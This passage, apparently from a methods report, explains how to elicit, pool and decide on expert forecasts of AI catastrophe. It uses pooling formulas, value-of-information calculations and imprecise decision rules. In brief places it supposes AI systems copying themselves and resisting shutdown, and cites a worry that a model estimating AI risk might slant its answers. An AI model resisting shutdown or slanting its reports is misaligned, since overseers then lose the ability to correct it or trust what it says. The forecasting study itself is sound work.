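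Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking this century, but the sceptics thought AI would take centuries longer to displace humans. When the question covered the next 1,000 years, the medians were close. That question also counted lesser harms, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, so the longer period doesn't fully explain why the medians were close. The gap at 2100 still matters to a government because it would prepare differently for a danger expected in 2045 than for one expected in 2450.

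Some sceptics also thought their own numbers were alarming. One wrote that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

#### What would change their minds

Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates, and preferred those that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, while several more years without one would reassure the concerned group. But even the answer to this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage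 points to 21.5.

The groups mostly wanted to know different things. The most useful questions for the concerned participants were about progress in alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Learning about near-term economic effects or many measures of AI capability, both common topics in public debate, would hardly change either group's views.

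Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The organisers think participants would mainly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. However, if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep its view long after it should have changed it.

The collaboration shows how committed opponents respond to one another, but members of an ordinary panel may respond differently. It was also small, and the sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as their opponents.

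### Why discussion changed so little

The 2022 tournament had the same result on a larger scale. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive explanations. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same people expected other forecasters' long-range estimates to be higher than they were.

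Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit a more charitable one. Someone who expects slow progress followed by a sudden danger would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. And two people who start with different probabilities should keep disagreeing if the evidence they share is about equally likely under both views. Four months of reading in 2022 may have provided very little evidence to distinguish a world heading for catastrophe in 2070 from one that wasn't.

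Changes of mind are uncommon in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The usual result was a better understanding of the problem and no clear winner. These figures probably make adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is, because the sample included only people who had completed one. Many of those scholars could also run an experiment to test their theories, which opponents on AI catastrophe can't do.

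An organiser should therefore judge a panel by whether it reveals which facts the members disagree about, not by how far their answers converge.

### Ranking questions by how much they would change

A conditional tree is a way to find those facts. The interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a catastrophe, then for an event that would change that estimate a lot. The expert gives one new probability if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The interviewer can then ask what would change each of those estimates, which adds branches to the tree.

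In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters this way and turned their answers into 75 questions about AI. A question is useful only if it has a reasonable chance of getting an answer that would change someone's estimate. An alien invasion would change many forecasts, but it is too unlikely to be worth asking about. The interviewers therefore asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening.

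The **value of information** measures how much a person expects the answer to change their belief. Information theory has a standard way to calculate this. It starts with entropy, which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. Entropy is zero when the probability p is 0 or 1, and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If a person gives the new question a probability q of being answered yes, the value of information is the entropy they expect to lose:

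value = H(now) − [q × H(if yes) + (1 − q) × H(if no)]

Dividing this by H(now) gives the question's value as a share of the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a participant who starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and gives a question a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. This question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question worth 5–10% or more.

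The **value of discrimination** measures how much the answer would narrow or widen the gap between two people. Suppose the organiser of the invented panel asks B and D about two events that could happen by the end of 2030:

| Event | Expert | Probability of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | B | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
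| | D | 60% | 14% | 4% |
| AI companies' revenue doubles | B | 50% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| | D | 50% | 11% | 9% |

Each expert's numbers average to their current estimate, 1% for B and 10% for D. An organiser should check this, because people often get it wrong. By the formula, the question about shutdown is worth about 7% as much as an oracle to B and 5% as much to D. The question about revenue is worth less than 0.2% as much as an oracle to either.

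B and D are now 9 percentage points apart. The shutdown question would leave them 11 points apart after a yes and 3.5 after a no. If the organiser puts the chance of a yes at 40%, midway between the two experts' probabilities, the expected gap is 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 6.5 points. The revenue question would leave a gap of 9.9 or 8.1 points, which averages to 9, so it isn't expected to narrow the gap.

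If two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happened can't shrink the expected gap, in percentage points, between their forecasts of catastrophe, because any narrowing after one answer is offset, on average, by a widening after the other. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI, which helps explain why Rosenberg and colleagues found no question resolving by 2030 that would close much of the gap.

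Whether a yes on shutdown would bring B and D closer together also depends on the measure. Their estimates would be further apart in percentage points than they are now, but D's would be less than five times B's instead of ten times. An organiser should report both the difference and the ratio.

McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate the questions from the interviews and the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Of the 13 interview questions in the comparison, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question overall asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. It was 6.3% as informative as knowing the final outcome for certain, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

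These ratings come from only eight people, all relatively sceptical about the risk, and most of them made their forecasts quickly. The interviews took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter ones that produce one or two questions each. We also don't know whether people will react to events as they predict. The organisers can check this from 2030, when many of the questions will have answers.

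### Separating artefacts from disagreement

It is worth checking how much of the gap between the groups is real before spending weeks looking for cruxes. Among the tournament's superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers ran from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians is much smaller than the spread within either group.

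Some of this spread probably means very little. A forecaster who writes 1 in a billion and one who writes 1 in a trillion are both saying extinction won't happen, and may have chosen the number of zeros almost at random. Nearly all the experts thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely, yet their answers for it were even more scattered than those for 2100. But we can't dismiss a gap between 0.1% and 40% this way.

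Psychologists check questionnaires by giving them to the same people twice. An organiser can adapt the idea:

1. **Have the experts restate the event.** Before giving a number, each expert describes in their own words what would count. They also judge the same borderline cases, such as a pandemic whose virus AI helped to design, or a war in which AI chose the targets. If their judgements differ, fix the question.
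2. **Ask again in another form.** About a month later, ask the same people the same question with different wording and a different answer scale, without showing them their earlier answers. With a large group, randomise who gets which version first.
3. **Measure the change within each person.** Divide each expert's higher answer by their lower one and take the median of the results.
4. **Measure the gap between people.** Do the same for every pair of experts.
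5. **Compare the two.** A gap between two experts that is no larger than the usual change within one expert may be an artefact. Use the conditional questions on the larger gaps.

The invented panel might answer as follows:

| Expert | First answer | A month later | Change within the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2-fold |
| B | 1% | 2% | 2-fold |
| C | 5% | 3% | 1.7-fold |
| D | 10% | 10% | None |
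| E | 40% | 20% | 2-fold |

The median expert's two answers differ by a factor of two. Across the ten pairs of experts, the median gap between first answers is a factor of ten. C and D differ by only a factor of two, so the organiser has no good evidence that they disagree. A and E differ by a factor of 400, which twofold changes in each expert's answers can't explain. When the organiser shows each expert both of their answers, all five keep the first.

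The comparison can understate the effect of the format, because people who remember their first answer will repeat it, or overstate it, because a major news story between the two dates can change their real opinions. An expert who misreads the question in the same way both times will look consistent, which is why restating the event comes first. A change that moves everyone in the same direction needs separate attention. An organiser who saw anything like the 600,000-fold fall in the 912 graduates' median, which is an extreme example, would have to fix the scale before studying the disagreement.

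### Language models as stand-in panels

A panel of language models costs almost nothing to rerun, so it is tempting to use one in place of people. Lorenz and Fritz built one with five personas, including a malware analyst and a security compliance officer, and used a language model as the facilitator. They tested it mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

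In one test, the panel predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given other results on the same tasks. The two main models' predictions were off by about five percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation fell sharply and turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. The predictions therefore relied on prior information about the agents and didn't just extend a pattern in the numbers.

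In other tests, Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts, on malware, ransomware and melting ice sheets. On malware, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of the two human panels, much closer than the human panels were to each other. The models did worse on ice sheets, where the human experts were also least certain. The models' median estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 in a hotter world were about half the human experts' median.

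None of these tests involved the probability of an AI catastrophe, or of anything comparably rare. Success rates on cybersecurity tasks are ordinary percentages that someone can look up. In simulated games, language models overestimated the probability of rare events severalfold, so their accuracy on benchmarks is little reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk.

When five personas run on the same model, their agreement mostly reflects that model and shouldn't be treated as agreement among five experts. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 after seeing the facilitator's summary. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty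 by the spread in the first round and by the differences between models.

Jackson and colleagues raise two further problems. A model that estimates the danger of AI is assessing systems much like itself, and a more capable one might recognise why it was being asked and slant its answers. Policymakers may also refuse to act on a model's estimate, however accurate.

Language models may be more useful for testing the questions. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the typical ransom were far too low. Their written reasons showed that four of the five personas in each panel had multiplied the amount victims pay by the share who pay, both of which were in the briefing. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human experts' median. An organiser could test a draft question about AI catastrophe the same way and fix ambiguities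 before any expert sees it.

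## Combine the answers

After discussion, the five members of the invented panel still say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%, but whoever commissioned the panel will probably want one number. Pooling means combining several answers into one by a formula. For these five answers, the common formulas give results from 0.1% to 11.2%.

### Four formulas

The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, here 11.2%. The **median** is the middle answer, 5%.

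The **geometric mean of odds**, also called logarithmic pooling, uses odds instead of probabilities. An expert who gives a probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. The organiser multiplies the odds of all n experts, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

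The panel's odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 0.667. The fifth root of their product is 0.033, which gives 3.2%.

**Extremising** moves a pooled answer further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For example, squaring odds of 0.033 gives odds of 0.0011, or a probability of about 0.1%.

Either mean can also give some experts more weight than others. The performance weights lower the panel's arithmetic mean to about 5% and its geometric mean of odds to about 1.1%.

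Changing one expert's answer reveals how differently the formulas treat extreme views:

| Formula | Original answers | A says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | E says 80% instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 11.2% | 19.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely changes with how low the low ones are. With the geometric mean of odds, one sceptic can cut the panel's answer to a quarter of its value by making their own answer a thousand times smaller. The panel's answer should fall if A has strong evidence that a catastrophe is nearly impossible, but the difference between tiny probabilities may mean nothing, as with A's "1 in 20,000". A single answer of zero also makes this mean zero. An organiser can replace zeros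 with a minimum value, but then the result depends on the minimum chosen.

### What each formula assumes about the experts

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each formula gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct if the experts describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance for the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The mean suits the invented panel if exactly one expert has the right picture of how AI will develop and each is equally likely to be that expert.

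Multiplying the odds is correct if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose one AI model examines a picture and another examines the text that came with it. Both start at 50% and reach 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. Either mean, or the median, would stay at 80%. The main argument for extremising is that when people with different information agree, they should all become more confident. If both models had examined the same picture, 80% would be right, and multiplying would count the picture twice.

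AI experts are somewhere in between, probably nearer the second case, because they share so much of their evidence. That favours some kind of average over multiplication.

Multiplication also depends on where the experts started. If they all began with the same probability before looking at their own evidence, each answer includes that starting probability, and the organiser has to remove the extra copies:

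combined odds = product of the five odds ÷ (starting odds)⁴

The invented panel's combined probability is about 1 in 25 million with a starting point of 50%. It is 79% with a starting point of 1%, because C, D and E must each have found evidence of danger to end up well above 1%.

The same problem affects extremising. Squaring the odds moves the panel's 3.2% further from 50%, down to 0.1%. If the experts started at 1%, the organiser should instead move the answer further from 1%, which raises it to 9.8% with the equivalent adjustment. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for a pooling formula very similar to the geometric mean of odds, that a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than harm. But for AI catastrophe, nobody knows the right starting point.

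No formula that uses only the experts' probabilities can be right for every panel. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) explains that the ideal combination depends on how all the experts' forecasts relate to one another and to the event, which a decision-maker often doesn't know. For example, three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and whoever has the king wins. Two players look at their own cards, and each privately says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, but every averaging formula gives 50%.

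Tammet and colleagues estimated the loss from using the wrong formula by simulating a gambler who bets at even odds and divides their money between the two outcomes according to the pooled probability. When the arithmetic mean was correct, using the geometric mean of odds cost the gambler about 0.1% of their wealth per bet, compared with betting on the true probability. Multiplying the odds cost about 6%. When the evidence was separate and multiplication was correct, the arithmetic mean cost about 6% and the geometric mean 5%.

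The choice between the two means therefore hardly mattered when the arithmetic mean was correct. It would matter much more for a pair like A and E, whose arithmetic mean is 20% and whose geometric mean of odds is 2.5%. A gambler who used 2.5% when 20% was correct would lose about 23% per bet.

### New evidence, and the order of combining

Suppose that a new test result is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and that all five experts agree on this. The organiser can update each expert's answer and then pool, or pool first and then update the single number. A formula is **externally Bayesian** if the result is the same either way:

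| Formula | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Median | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 27.8% | 38.7% |

The median passes the test here because the panel has an odd number of members. With an even number, the organiser has to average the two middle answers and can get two different results.

External Bayesianity is attractive because the panel's answer shouldn't depend on whether the organiser shares new evidence before or after combining the experts' answers. But it isn't a decisive argument against the arithmetic mean. E thought the test result more likely than A did, so E should gain some credibility when the result arrives. If the organiser reweights the experts according to how likely each thought the result was, the arithmetic mean gives 38.7% in either order.

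Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling partly because it is externally Bayesian. But the brief describes the property incorrectly, as meaning that the order in which experts are combined doesn't matter. Pooling experts in pairs with equal weights lacks that property, as B, D and E (1%, 10% and 40%) demonstrate:

| Order | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| B with D, then E | 13.0% | 22.8% |
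| D with E, then B | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| All three at once | 8.3% | 17.0% |

When experts' answers are combined one at a time, the last expert to join counts for half of the result. The brief's appendix gives an example in which two orders produce the same result, but the third expert counts for half in both, so plain averaging passes the same test. An organiser can avoid the problem by pooling all the answers at once.

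Lohn also applies logarithmic pooling to the three masses for evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. For each mass, the organiser takes the geometric mean of the experts' values, then rescales the three results to add up to 1. For the invented panel, this gives a Belief of about 1% and a Plausibility of 70%. Unlike with Dempster's rule, the result stays the same if each expert is joined by another who gives the same values. But zeros are a problem here too, because one expert's zero makes the pooled mass zero. Lohn's two readings of a 20% answer were [0.2, 0.8, 0] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. If one expert gives each, the pooled masses for evidence against and ignorance are both zero, which makes catastrophe certain. An organiser who pools masses this way should ask experts to give each mass a value above zero.

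*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another objection to the geometric mean of odds, which is that pooling each outcome separately can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes: extinction, permanent loss of control, and neither. Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome one third, for a total of 100%. Rescaling the three pooled answers fixes the total, but then the probability of a catastrophe depends on how many outcomes the organiser listed.

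### Which formula has worked best

Almost any pooled answer is better than picking one forecaster at random. *Kairosis* (2024) examines 650 Metaculus questions. The average Brier penalty on them was 0.179 for individual forecasts and 0.138 for the median forecast.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known comparison of formulas. It used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median, and extremising it improved accuracy further.

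On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the three simple formulas finished in the same order. Lower numbers are better on both measures, and the logarithmic one punishes confident mistakes more heavily:

| Formula | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

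The differences between the formulas are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching between any of them, reducing the Brier penalty of the geometric mean from 0.130 to 0.116.

Extremising has a less consistent record. A power of 2.5 made the Metaculus results slightly worse, while a power of 1.5 improved them. An analyst can always find some power that would have improved past forecasts, unless they were perfectly calibrated. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020, which extremising could correct, but they were much better calibrated afterwards. When an analyst repeatedly chose the power that had worked best on the previous 100 questions, the results over about 200 later questions were almost the same as the median's.

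Studies that pool language models' forecasts also differ on which method works best. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the median had a Brier score of 0.197 and the geometric mean of odds had 0.194, which is far too close to show that either is better. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a weighted arithmetic mean of probabilities beat a weighted geometric mean of odds for all 28 pairs tested in one group of models. The paper presents this group as a case where the arithmetic mean succeeds, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the geometric mean can do worse.

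None of this is strong evidence about how to combine forecasts of AI catastrophe. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary questions where the formulas give similar answers, whereas the invented panel's arithmetic mean is more than three times its geometric mean of odds. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 3.2% scores only 0.001 worse than one of 0.1%.

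The geometric mean of odds may also have scored better on Metaculus partly because forecasters there tended to expect more events than happened. When most answers are below 50%, it is usually lower than the arithmetic mean, so it would have corrected some of that error by accident. If AI experts underestimate the danger, using the geometric mean would make their pooled answer worse.

A direct test of the formulas would need roughly 50 to 70 comparable, independent events to favour 3.2% over 11.2%, or the reverse, by 20 to 1. The organiser should therefore choose a formula before seeing any answers, explain the choice and publish the individual answers so that others can try other formulas. For a headline, the median is a reasonable default, because a single zero or very high answer cannot move it far. Someone calculating expected harm has more reason to use the arithmetic mean, provided they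 consider each expert equally likely to be right.

### Pooling ranges

The panel's ranges were 0.01% to 1% for A, 0.1% to 5% for B, 1% to 15% for C, 5% to 20% for D and 10% to 70% for E. There are three simple ways to combine them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only what every expert accepts | No common overlap |
| Keep everything that any expert accepts | 0.01% to 70% |
| Average the lower ends and the upper ends | 3.2% to 22.2% |

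**The overlap** contains the probabilities that every expert would accept. This panel has no overlap, which is a useful finding that the organiser should report. Even when an overlap exists, it is a poor measure of the panel's uncertainty because adding experts can shrink it but never widen it. A large panel with many different views could therefore produce a very narrow range that looks like precise knowledge.

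**The full envelope** covers every expert's range. In terms of betting prices, it describes a committee that buys or sells only when all its members agree. But A and E set both ends, so the answers from B, C and D don't affect the result. Adding an expert can never narrow the envelope, and one eccentric answer can make it too wide to be useful. The organiser could drop the most extreme ranges, but should announce the rule for doing so before collecting any answers.

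**The averaged ends** give a range of 3.2% to 22.2%, which looks the most useful of the results but is the easiest to misread. Expert A's own range lies entirely outside it, and expert E's overlaps it only above 10%. Its width, 19 percentage points, is the average width of the five experts' ranges, so it reflects how unsure a typical member is and does not measure how much the members disagree. If half of a panel said exactly 0% and the other half said exactly 100%, the averaged range would be a single point, 50%.

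The result of averaging the ends also depends on the scale used. Taking the geometric mean of the odds at each end gives a range of 0.6% to 12.3% instead. All three methods assume that the experts meant the same thing by their ranges, which the organiser should check first.

An organiser with room for only one range should give the envelope and say how many experts accept each of several values inside it. In the invented panel, two experts accept 0.5%, two accept 3%, three accept 12% and one accepts 50%.

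### When a panel is divided

The 2023 adversarial collaboration had 11 sceptics, with a median of 0.1%, and 11 concerned participants, with a median of 25%. If every participant had given their group's median, the arithmetic mean would be 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds 1.8%, but no participant would believe either figure. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, would also be 12.6%, but adding one sceptic would lower it to 0.1%, and adding one concerned participant instead would raise it to 25%.

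The 2022 tournament's organisers reported their two groups' answers separately. On extinction from AI by 2100, they had answers from 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts, so a combined median would have leaned towards the superforecasters.

Weighting forecasters doesn't remove this problem. Hadshar reports that the 20% of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower medians, 0.088% for the superforecasters and 0.24% for the experts. Using only those people would have cut the experts' 3% to about a twelfth and closed most of the gap between the groups. But the top 20% of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters also got their higher scores by predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Weighting people by this score could therefore hide a real disagreement.

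A combined probability can help someone make a decision even if no expert believes it. If a minister thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the minister should use 12.6%. A minister who thinks the sceptics are four times as likely to be right should use 5.1%. But because the minister chose the weights, the result is the minister's own judgement, and a report shouldn't present it as the panel's view.

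An organiser should check that clusters exist before reporting them, because it is easy to split an ordinary spread of opinions into two "camps". The gap between clusters should be much larger than the amount by which one expert's answers usually vary, and the experts on each side should give different reasons. The invented panel's numbers aren't enough to tell whether it has clusters. The largest gap is the tenfold one between A and B, and splitting the panel there would leave A alone.

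Suppose, however, that the discussion reveals a clear division. A and B think people will always be able to switch AI systems off, while C, D and E expect advanced systems to resist. The organiser could then report the following:

| | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.1% and 1% | 5%, 10% and 40% |
| Probabilities that all members accept | 0.1% to 1% | 10% to 15% |
| Full envelope of their ranges | 0.01% to 5% | 1% to 70% |
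| Main reason | People can switch dangerous systems off | Advanced systems will resist being switched off |
| New estimate if testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | B: 3% | D: 14% |

The ranges within each group share some values, but no value is common to all five. A suitable headline would be: "Two of our five experts put the risk at 1% or less and three at 5% or more. The two groups disagree about whether people could switch off a dangerous system." The organiser should also explain how they chose the five experts, so that readers don't assume the whole field is split three to two.

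## Decide when the probability is a range

Suppose a government can buy a precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the chance of an AI catastrophe, which would cost 50 units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected cost is 50p without the precaution and 1 + 25p with it, so the precaution is worth buying if p is above 4%. The invented panel's arithmetic mean (11.2%) and median (5%) are above 4%, but its geometric mean of odds (3.2%) is below it, so the decision depends on how the government pools the panel's five answers.

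A range makes the decision harder only if it contains the threshold. If the government put the loss from the catastrophe at 5,000 units instead of 50, the threshold would fall to 0.04%. All three pooled answers and the entire ranges of four of the five experts would then be high enough to justify buying. But with a loss of 50, the threshold is inside the panel's averaged range of 3.2% to 22.2%, so the government needs a rule for choosing.

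### Rules for choosing

Over that range, the expected loss is between 1.6 and 11.1 without the precaution and between 1.8 and 6.6 with it.

Under the **worst-case rule**, the government picks the option whose highest expected loss is lower. It buys, because that loss is 6.6 if it buys and 11.1 if it doesn't. Under the **best-case rule**, it compares the lowest expected losses, which are 1.8 if it buys and 1.6 if it doesn't, so it doesn't buy.

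**Minimax regret** picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how much higher its expected loss is than the better option's. If the probability is 3.2%, the expected loss is 0.2 higher with the precaution than without it. If the probability is 22.2%, the expected loss is 4.6 higher without the precaution. The government therefore buys the precaution, since its maximum regret is 0.2, compared with 4.6 for going without.

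The **Hurwicz criterion** is a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

score = w × highest expected loss + (1 − w) × lowest expected loss

The weight w runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. The government picks the option with the lower score, so it buys unless w is below about 4%, which happens to match the 4% threshold.

**E-admissibility** allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. **Maximality** rules out an option only if another option is better at every probability in the range. Not buying is best at 3.2% and buying is best at 22.2%, so both rules allow either choice. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, as Troffaes (2018) notes in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*.

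| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 11.1 | 6.6 | Buy |
| Best case | 1.6 | 1.8 | Don't buy |
| Minimax regret | 4.6 | 0.2 | Buy |
| Hurwicz with w = 50% | 6.4 | 4.2 | Buy |
| E-admissibility and maximality | Better below 4% | Better above 4% | Either |

In this example, every rule that gives a single answer amounts to picking one probability from the range and comparing it with 4%. This works because there are only two options and their expected losses both rise in a straight line with p. The worst-case rule uses the upper end of the range, the best-case rule uses the lower end, minimax regret uses the midpoint, 12.7%, and the Hurwicz criterion uses a point that depends on w. A government that uses one of these rules is therefore still acting on a point estimate, chosen according to its attitude to uncertainty.

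Someone has to choose the Hurwicz weight, w. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) describes a way to measure it from the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray. An adviser could ask the minister to compare two prospects. One is a loss somewhere between 0 and 50 units, with no further information. The other is a lottery with a known probability of losing 50 units and otherwise no loss. The minister's w is the probability at which the two prospects seem equally bad to them.

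Minimax regret requires a complete list of options, because adding one can reverse the choice between two others. In Denœux's example, an investor is choosing among four shares. The second has a maximum regret of 26 and the fourth 27, so the investor buys the second. Then a fifth share becomes available that would pay 100 in one economic scenario and nothing in the other two. Its maximum regret is 49, so the investor doesn't want it. But it raises the second share's maximum regret to 30 and leaves the fourth's at 27, so the investor now buys the fourth. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that, under complete ignorance, a few reasonable-looking conditions leave only rules that depend on the best and worst outcomes of each option. One of their conditions excludes this kind of reversal.

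### How much the range matters

The same rules give different answers for different ranges:

| Range | Worst case | Minimax regret | Hurwicz: buy if w is above | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, averaged ends: 3.2% to 22.2% | Buy | Buy | 4% | Either |
| Panel, full envelope: 0.01% to 70% | Buy | Buy | 6% | Either |
| Panel, geometric mean of odds at each end: 0.6% to 12.3% | Buy | Buy | 29% | Either |
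| Expert A: 0.01% to 1% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Never | Don't buy |
| Expert B: 0.1% to 5% | Buy | Don't buy | 80% | Either |
| Expert D: 5% to 20% | Buy | Buy | Always | Buy |

Using the full envelope instead of the averaged range changes none of the decisions, although the envelope is almost four times as wide. The worst-case loss rises to 35 without the precaution and 18.5 with it, and the maximum regret is 16.5 for not buying and 1 for buying. The formula used to pool the ends of the ranges can change an optimist's decision. With w at 10%, the government buys under the averaged range but not under the range from the geometric mean of odds.

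The worst-case rule and minimax regret give opposite answers for Expert B's range. The worst-case rule favours buying because the upper end, 5%, is just above the break-even point of 4%. Minimax regret favours not buying, because buying would save only 0.25 units at 5% but waste almost a full unit at 0.1%.

### When there is a third option

Suppose the government could also buy a half-measure that costs 0.55 and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a quarter. Its expected loss is 0.55 + 37.5p, which is lower than that of the full precaution if p is below 3.6%, and lower than that of doing nothing if p is above 4.4%. Neither alternative is better than the half-measure throughout the range, so maximality allows it. But the half-measure is not the best of the three at any value of p, so E-admissibility rules it out.

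Tossing a coin between the full precaution and nothing gives an expected loss of 0.5 + 37.5p, which is lower than the half-measure's at every probability. Troffaes uses a similar argument for E-admissibility, since no random mixture of options can be better than an E-admissible one at every probability. The worst-case rule, by contrast, can select an option that a random mixture beats at every probability. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, the rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 either way, although a random choice between two of the others would pay 2.4 on average whichever way the coin landed.

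Few governments would choose a safety policy by coin toss, so this isn't a strong practical reason to reject a half-measure. A better reason is that the half-measure isn't the right choice at any probability.

### When the precaution is risky too

Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk. A pause in one country, for example, might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. Suppose taking the precaution creates a new probability, q, of a separate loss of 50. The expected loss with the precaution is then 1 + 25p + 50q, and each percentage point of q raises the threshold value of p for taking the precaution by two percentage points.

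If the experts say only that q is between 0 and 10%, the worst case with the precaution rises from 6.6 to 11.6. This is higher than the 11.1 without it, so a government that follows the worst-case rule no longer buys the precaution. Minimax regret also favours not buying, which has a maximum regret of 4.6, compared with 5.2 for buying. The Hurwicz criterion favours not buying at every weight, because both the best and the worst case are now lower without the precaution.

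Buying the precaution could still be right. If p is 11.2% and q is 1%, it lowers the expected loss from 5.6 to 4.3, so E-admissibility and maximality still allow both options. The worst-case rule doesn't always favour the option called a precaution, and here the result depends on whether the upper end of q is above 9.1%. An organiser who asks for the risk of inaction should also ask for the risk of the proposed action, in the same format, so that the two can be compared.

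### Two bets that guarantee a gain

The best-known objection to ranges comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other:

- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

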